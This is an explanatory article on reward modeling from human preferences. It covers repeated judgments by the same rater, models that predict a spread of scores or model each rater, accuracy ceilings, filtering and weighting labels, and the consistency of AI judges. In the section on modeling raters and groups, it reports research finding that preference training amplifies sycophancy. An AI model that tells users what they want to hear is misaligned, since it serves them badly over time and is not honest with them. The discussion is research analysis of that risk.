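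A developer with a budget of 10,000 two-way comparisons could set aside 1,000 of them for 100 randomly chosen items, with five raters judging each item twice. Fifty raters could share this work, each judging ten items on two occasions. The other 9,000 comparisons would go to 9,000 items with one rater each.

| Part of the project | Items | Raters per item | Judgments per rater | Total judgments |
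|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated subset | 100 | 5 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Single labels | 9,000 | 1 | 1 | 9,000 |
| Whole project | 9,100 | | | 10,000 |

The project covers 9,100 items instead of 10,000 because 900 judgments, or 9% of the budget, go to extra labels for the 100 repeated items, which would have needed one label each anyway. With 9% fewer items, the standard error of an average over the whole project rises by at most about 5%.

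In return, the developer gets 500 pairs of answers from the same rater and ten pairs of raters to compare on each item. Suppose raters disagree with themselves 25% of the time and with each other 35% of the time, so the average τ is 0.20. If items vary moderately in τ and no small group of raters dominates the results, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.29. Lasting differences would then account for between 16% and 41% of the disagreement. That range is wide, but it would rule out lasting differences as the source of most of the disagreement. Doubling the subset to 2,000 judgments would narrow the interval for τ to about 0.14 to 0.26.

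Two raters on 250 items would give similar precision for the same 1,000 judgments. This would cover more kinds of items but give less information about each one. In either case, the subset measures the average over many items. Under the worst-case bound given earlier, a guaranteed estimate for a single item could take 3,830 repeat pairs, which is 7,660 of the project's 10,000 judgments. For ratings on a scale, fully following the guideline of 60 raters and 30 items would take 3,600 judgments, so a project of this size might have to accept less precise estimates of the variance components.

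Raters who don't come back increase the cost. In the two-week study by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 of 30 raters finished. At that rate, the developer would need to recruit about 94 raters to keep 50, and the subset would take about 1,440 judgments. The first-round labels from raters who left could still be used as ordinary labels. A project that already collects several labels per item, as HelpSteer3-Preference does, would need to pay only for the second judgments. With 100 items and five returning raters each, that would be 500 judgments.

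Collecting the subset first makes sense because its results can guide the rest of the spending. If inconsistency is large and new raters are costly, the formula for the best n may favor some repeats in a small, carefully scored test set. The estimates don't have to be very precise for this purpose. In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 4, choosing two judgments per rater instead of three raises the error variance by only 1%, and choosing four raises it by 4%.

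If raters are cheap to add and the developer plans to average out all disagreement, whatever its cause, the subset won't change any decision, and the 900 judgments are better used on new items.

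## How can repeated judgments be used in training a reward model?

Repeated judgments can help a developer decide whether to use one reward model for everyone, and estimate the highest accuracy any reward model could reach. A few projects have also used them to drop or reweight labels, which is riskier because it can change whose preferences the model learns.

### What a 60/40 split teaches a reward model

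Suppose 60% of labels favor response A over response B, as in the wedding-invitation example. A standard reward model looks for the gap d between the two scores that makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = −0.6 · ln P − 0.4 · ln(1 − P), where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

P is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A, and d is A's score minus B's. When 60% of judgments favor A, the slope of the loss with respect to d is P − 0.6, so the loss is smallest when P is 0.6 and d is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The loss is the same whether every rater wavers or two groups of raters firmly disagree. Either way, A gets the higher score, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward A for everyone.

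The table shows how often users would receive the response they would choose on a given day, if they resemble the raters. The middle rows show the two populations that are indistinguishable with two answers per rater.

| Population | A for everyone | Each person's favored response |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| 40% always pick A, 20% always pick B, 40% flip a coin | 60% | 80% |
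| 63% lean toward A and 37% toward B, and all pick their favorite 89% of the time | 60% | 89% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 100% |

In the first population, labels differ only by chance, so averaging more of them gives a better estimate of A's small lead. A separate model for the people who happened to pick B would fit only noise. In the last population, giving everyone A fails the same 40% of people every time, so the developer has a reason to model raters or groups separately. This is the choice between denoising and personalizing in the decision rule from Saravanan and colleagues.

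Many developers reduce several labels to a majority vote before training. A 60/40 split in favor of response A then becomes a single label for A, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' predicted scores grows. Only other data or a penalty on large scores limits that gap. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this overconfidence using HelpSteer2, where several raters scored each response from 1 to 5. A reward model trained on the combined scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice. The gap was still 1.22 where raters disagreed, and 1.34 where some strongly preferred one response and some the other.

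With more than two responses, the fitted scores can rank two responses in the opposite order from the one most raters prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what mood they are in. They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average chance of beating another response.

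Suppose 60% of raters firmly rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%. If each pair comes up equally often, B's fitted score is about 0.3 points higher than A's, although most raters prefer A. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but it results from how the scores are fitted and not from a decision by the developer.

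### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. In a common version, the model outputs a mean M and a variance V for each response, and the chance that a beats b is:

P(a over b) = Φ((M_a − M_b) / √(V_a + V_b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a 60% chance requires the fraction inside the brackets to be about 0.25. A mean gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 fits the 60/40 split as well as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10, so a two-way split on one pair doesn't determine the spread.

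Zhang and colleagues also use how strongly raters preferred a response. Their model treats a difference in scores below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. When raters disagree, fitting strong preferences on both sides therefore requires a wide spread of scores, but fitting slight ones doesn't. They compared several models on 500 pairs from each of two datasets.

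| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, trained on winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, trained on strength | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicted share of raters giving each score | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.65 |

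Detection is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that raters agree on, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model trained on strength detects some disagreement without losing accuracy, but a detection score of 0.58 to 0.65 is still a weak signal for deciding what to do with a particular pair.

A predicted spread also mixes lasting disagreement between raters with wavering by individual raters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than error, because they linked more than 75% of the disputed pairs they read to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. However, they didn't use repeated judgments, and a rater can easily waver over how long an answer should be.

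A developer could use a repeated subset to train one small model to predict whether a rater will repeat an answer, and another to predict whether two raters will agree. Twice the difference between the two predicted chances estimates τ for that kind of item. With a few hundred repeats, the models could use only a few broad inputs, such as the topic or the difference in length, but that might be enough to show that raters disagree consistently about tone but often change their own answers about formatting.

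### Modeling raters and groups

A rater-specific reward model adds each rater's own liking for a response, u, to the shared score:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (r_a − r_b) + (u_a − u_b)

Left unchecked, this model could explain every minority vote as a personal taste. Statisticians prevent this with shrinkage, which pulls each personal estimate toward zero. For ratings, the share of a rater's deviation to keep after n judgments of an item is:

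share kept = σ²_RI / (σ²_RI + σ²_E / n)

With the variance components from the earlier example (0.3 for taste and 0.5 for inconsistency), a rater who scores a response one point higher than expected gets an estimated taste of 0.38 after one judgment. If the rater's average is still one point high after two judgments, the estimate rises to 0.55. But if taste accounted for 0.7 of the same total and inconsistency for 0.1, the estimate after one judgment would be 0.88. The developer may be able to estimate only the combined 0.8 from single judgments, and so needs some repeats to know how much of each rater's deviation to treat as taste.

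*PEBS* (2026) uses shrinkage to calibrate a shared reward model separately for each of 1,394 people in PRISM who had scored at least six responses. Before calibration, the shared model picked the preferred response in 64% of pairs from people it hadn't seen in training. A model about one-fourteenth the size did about three points worse. That small difference might mean that much of the remaining variation is personal or random, but PRISM has too few true repeats to estimate how much of it any model could predict.

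Personalization doesn't always require repeats. A rater who picks the shorter response in 18 of 20 different pairs probably has a lasting taste for brevity, and a model can learn this even if the rater never sees the same pair twice. Repeats matter more for tastes that don't follow a simple pattern.

The data must at least show which labels came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, without information about raters, no method in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably estimate how much preferences vary between them. A similar problem arises in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that choices between two responses can be insufficient there when hidden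 groups of raters have different preferences, and that developers need richer feedback. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result that raters must rank three or more responses for such groups to be identified.

Rankings help because they can distinguish patterns of disagreement that separate comparisons from different people cannot. If raters produce all six possible orders of A, B and C equally often, every pair splits 50/50. The same is true if half the raters rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Full rankings would show six orders in the first case and two in the second. But a ranking records a rater's order on only one occasion, so it can't show whether the rater would give the same order on another. For example, a person might rank the shortest response first when they are in a hurry and last when they have more time.

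Methods for finding hidden groups of raters often alternate between estimating how likely each rater is to belong to each group and retraining each group's model using those estimates as weights. When each rater labels a single pair only once, two groups with consistent but opposing preferences fit the data exactly as well as one group whose members waver, so these methods need repeated labels to distinguish the two cases.

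*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) proposes keeping groups' preferences separate while training the reward model. The researchers simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, one preferring concise responses, one detailed and one technical. Raters were 80% to 85% consistent within their group. The researchers assigned the groups themselves, so they avoided the harder problem of finding groups among real people who sometimes change their minds.

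Learning people's preferences accurately can also have drawbacks. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that people who didn't know which model they were using consistently preferred models trained on PRISM's preference data. They warn that such training amplifies traits like sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which appeal in a short test but may serve people badly over months of use. Repeated judgments wouldn't reveal this problem, because a rater with a stable liking for flattery would give the same answer each time.

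### How accurate a reward model could be

Raters' inconsistency limits how accurate even a perfect reward model can be, and their self-agreement gives a range for that limit. As before, m is a rater's average answer to an item, from −1 for always B to +1 for always A. The best possible predictor always picks the rater's more likely answer, so it is right (1 + |m|) / 2 of the time. The rater's two answers match (1 + m²) / 2 of the time.

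Let s be self-agreement averaged over raters and items, so that the average of m² is 2s − 1. Since |m| is never more than 1, it is never smaller than m², and its average is therefore at least 2s − 1. The average of |m| also can't exceed the square root of the average of m². Together these give:

s ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

If raters agree with their own earlier judgments 68% of the time, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting their judgments is between 68% and 80%. The limit is 68% if raters are completely firm on some items and guess on the rest, and 80% if they lean equally strongly on every item. It can exceed self-agreement because the model can always predict a rater's more likely choice, whereas the rater sometimes makes the other one.

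A model that makes the same prediction for every rater has a lower ceiling, given by the same formula with between-rater agreement in place of s. When Abercrombie and colleagues' raters judged whether disputed texts were offensive, between-rater agreement was 68.3% and self-agreement was 74.4%. The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 68% and 80% of new labels for a single model of all raters, and between 74% and 85% for a model that predicts each rater separately. If both ceilings lie at the same point in their ranges, predicting each rater separately would raise the ceiling by about five or six points.

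*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* most directly compares a reward model with its raters' self-agreement. The researchers trained and tested only on the 291 pairs with strong preferences, which raters had repeated more often than slight ones. A language model used these labels to propose criteria that might explain the choices, such as whether a response made unjustified assumptions about the user. One run produced 12 such features. The researchers then fitted a logistic model that weighted the features to predict each choice, and tested it on people whose labels it hadn't used.

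| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the response without personal details | 55.0% |
| AI judge asked directly | 58.1% |
| Existing reward model, without the user's memories | 58.8% |
| AI judge given the criteria | 59.6% |
| New model, memory features only | 62.5% |
| New model, other features only | 67.0% |
| New model, all features | 72.8% |

The paper's introduction attributes the 59.6% to the direct judge, but its results section lists 58.1% for that judge. With either figure, the new model's lead is probably too large to be chance. The new model's accuracy has a margin of error of about five points, even before accounting for each person having given several labels.

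The researchers describe the model's 72.8% as approaching the raters' self-agreement of 73.9% on strong preferences. By the formula, that self-agreement puts the ceiling between 74% and 85%, so the model could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the ceiling. The retest was also small, with 34 matches in 46 comparisons, so the true self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%, and the ceiling anywhere from 60% to 91%.

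Ties also complicate the comparison, because the retest counted them as changed answers, while the formula assumes a choice between two options. If all 12 changed answers had been ties, and a forced choice had split them evenly, self-agreement would have been 87% and the ceiling at least that high. The formula also treats the first and repeat answers as interchangeable, but the researchers selected first answers for their strength and accepted any answer on the repeat.

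The new model was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident. This is compatible with the overall ceiling, because raters are presumably more consistent on some pairs than on others.

### Dropping labels

The memory study kept 291 of its 821 usable judgments, discarding 148 ties and 382 slight preferences. It didn't test whether discarding these produced a better reward model, which would have required training with and without the slight preferences and testing both models on the same pairs. The reported 72.8% also applies only to choices about which people felt strongly.

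Slight preferences still contain information. If a random error flips a label with probability e, the number of labels needed for a given precision grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2e)². Two answers from the same rater match with probability s = 1 − 2e(1 − e), so (1 − 2e)² equals 2s − 1. Based on the retest figures, this value is 0.17 for slight preferences and 0.48 for strong ones, so the 382 discarded labels contained roughly as much information as 140 strong ones. Giving them less weight instead of discarding them would have used some of that information.

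There is better evidence that the stated strength of a preference is informative. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) hid one rater's judgment at a time in HelpSteer3 and checked whether stronger judgments from the others predicted agreement with the hidden one. The results support using strength as a signal, but they can't show whether a strong preference means that one response is much better or that raters are less erratic on that pair. The dataset has no repeated judgments by the same rater to help separate the two.

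Asking every rater twice and keeping only the answers that match can distort the fitted scores. Suppose every rater has a 60% chance of picking A each time. Then 36% pick A twice and 16% pick B twice, so A wins 69% of the remaining labels. Its lead in fitted score doubles from 0.41 to 0.81, which makes the reward model overconfident about a close call. If the raters instead truly disagree, with 60% always picking A and 40% always picking B, the filter removes nothing and the lead stays at 0.41.

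If every gap between reward scores doubled, the ranking of responses would stay the same. But developers often balance the reward against a penalty for moving far from the original language model, and larger gaps make that penalty count for less. The gaps also won't all grow equally if raters are more consistent on some items than on others.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested a related filter in an older kind of task. Fifty people compared each pair of clips of a simulated figure trying to stand, walk or run. The researchers trained reward models on 100 pairs chosen for the highest between-rater agreement, for the lowest, or without regard to agreement. In the table, 1 means performing as well as a controller trained on the task's true reward.

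| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreed | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreed | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs that raters agreed on most was worse than choosing at random on two tasks and slightly better on the third, possibly because these pairs are often obvious and the model learns less from them about difficult cases. The comparison is fairly imprecise, because only about 173 pairs were usable and the highest-agreement and lowest-agreement groups had about 27 of them in common. No one judged a pair twice, so the experiment tested filtering by agreement between raters, not by raters' agreement with themselves.

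Later evidence on language models addresses the narrower practice of discarding minority votes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Bradley-Terry models trained on combined labels matched individual raters' labels 66.3% and 68.3% of the time on the two datasets, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for models trained on every label. These small differences could be due to chance. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues showed that a consistency filter can change verdicts about harm, but they didn't train a reward model on the filtered labels. They write that it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

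A useful test would train reward models on filtered, weighted and unfiltered labels, with the same labeling budget for each, and score them all on unfiltered labels from new raters. Filtering the test labels would make almost any filter look good, because it removes the answers that are hardest to predict.

### Weighting raters

Developers can also give more weight to raters who give the same answer when asked again. But raters with firm preferences agree with themselves more often, even when nobody is careless. Suppose half the raters pick A 95% of the time, while the other half find the responses close and pick B 65% of the time. The self-agreement rate is 90.5% for the first group and 54.5% for the second.

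| Treatment of raters | Share of labels for A | Fitted lead for A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 65% | 0.62 |
| Weight by self-agreement | 72% | 0.97 |
| Drop the less consistent half | 95% | 2.94 |

The filter removes all of these people, even though half of them lean toward B. If moderate views are more common in one community than another, weighting by consistency can also reduce that community's influence. Measuring carelessness on obvious pairs is safer, because a careful rater of any outlook should give the same answer to those twice. A reward model can then allow for each rater's error rate, much as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allowed for a constant error rate.

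*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) weighted people by their consistency, but only when evaluating models, not when training them. Ten people saw 1,800 scenarios involving a robot and chose one or more preferred actions from five options. Twenty scenarios appeared twice without warning, and each person's consistency on these set their weight in the overall evaluation score.

The weights made little difference. For the model that gained most from information about users, the weighted scores were 54.6 without this information and 71.4 with it. Simple averages over the ten people would have been 54.4 and 71.0. The weighted scores are slightly higher because the models did somewhat better on the more consistent people, as expected from the accuracy ceiling. With only twenty repeats per person, a simple match rate near 75% would have a standard error of about ten points, so many of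 the differences between people's weights may be due to chance.

The gain from user information is probably overstated too. The researchers tried different sets of profile details, such as personality or trust in robots, and reported the best one for each combination of person and model. Choosing the best result this way raises the score even if none of the details help.

### Running an AI judge more than once

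An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person. It can repeat a judgment cheaply and without remembering its previous answer, but it isn't necessarily consistent. *Rating Roulette* ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which the judge picks the better of two chatbots or declares a tie. Each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three by this measure, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

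These are older models, but later work also finds substantial variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on 29 questions. The reliability of a single score, measured as an intraclass correlation, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Differences between runs on the same question made up 44.7% of the variance in scores, and the typical deviation was 0.6 points.

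Much of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested AI scoring of student essays, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make a judge fully consistent. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4o's verdicts still vary at zero, while another study found no variation for open models run locally.

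Combining repeated judgments can improve accuracy. When *Rating Roulette* asked the judges whether summaries were faithful to their source, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run. These drops are no larger than the normal variation between runs, although the paper treats them as accuracy lost in exchange for consistency.

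Re-running a judge has the same limit as asking one person repeatedly. If a judge's lasting bias on an item is b and its scores vary between runs with variance v, the expected squared error of an average of k runs is:

b² + v / k

Running a judge more times shrinks only the second term. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero shifted each judge's average score by at most 9 points out of 1,000, so its severity was nearly the same with or without the added randomness. The paper concludes that repeating judgments makes an estimate more precise but does not remove its bias.

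In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small LLM judges scored 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and were 23 and 10 points too high on average. Averaging the three runs could hardly change these results, because the scores barely varied between runs.

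In the memory study, people preferred the response with personal details in 45% of the strong-preference pairs, but the direct AI judge chose it in 67% and an existing reward model given the same details chose it in 81%. A reward model trained on these judges' labels would learn to favor personalized responses too much, and repeating the judgments would not correct this bias.

Using several different judges helps more than repeating one judge, as long as their biases differ. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates systematic bias from random noise to help developers allocate judgments among models. In *MÖVE* (2026), an evaluation for German public services, faithfulness scores had a standard deviation of 0.043 between runs of one judge and 0.100 between three judges. If the second figure comes from single runs, averaging ten runs of one judge would reduce the variance around the average judge by about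 17%, while averaging one run from each of three judges would reduce it by 67%. Neither approach would remove a bias that all judges share.

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More than the Patient*, tested a much larger range of judges by combining 11 models with different wordings and scoring methods. Across 189 interviews, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in symptom scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5%. The dependability of a single setup was 0.11, and averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three answer formats raised it only to 0.53.

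In Lin's study, setups that gave more consistent results across random runs also tended to match patients' own reports better (a correlation of 0.76), so repeated runs can help a developer spot a poor judge. But correcting bias required outside information. Using 40 patients' questionnaire results to adjust each setup's threshold for depression raised accuracy from 61% to 75%.

AI judges also fail to show when people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed, almost the same rate as for pairs on which they agreed (73.1%). If 60% of raters consistently prefer A, 40% consistently prefer B, and the judge picks A on every run, its labels look unanimous and provide no evidence to a reward model trained on them that anyone prefers B.
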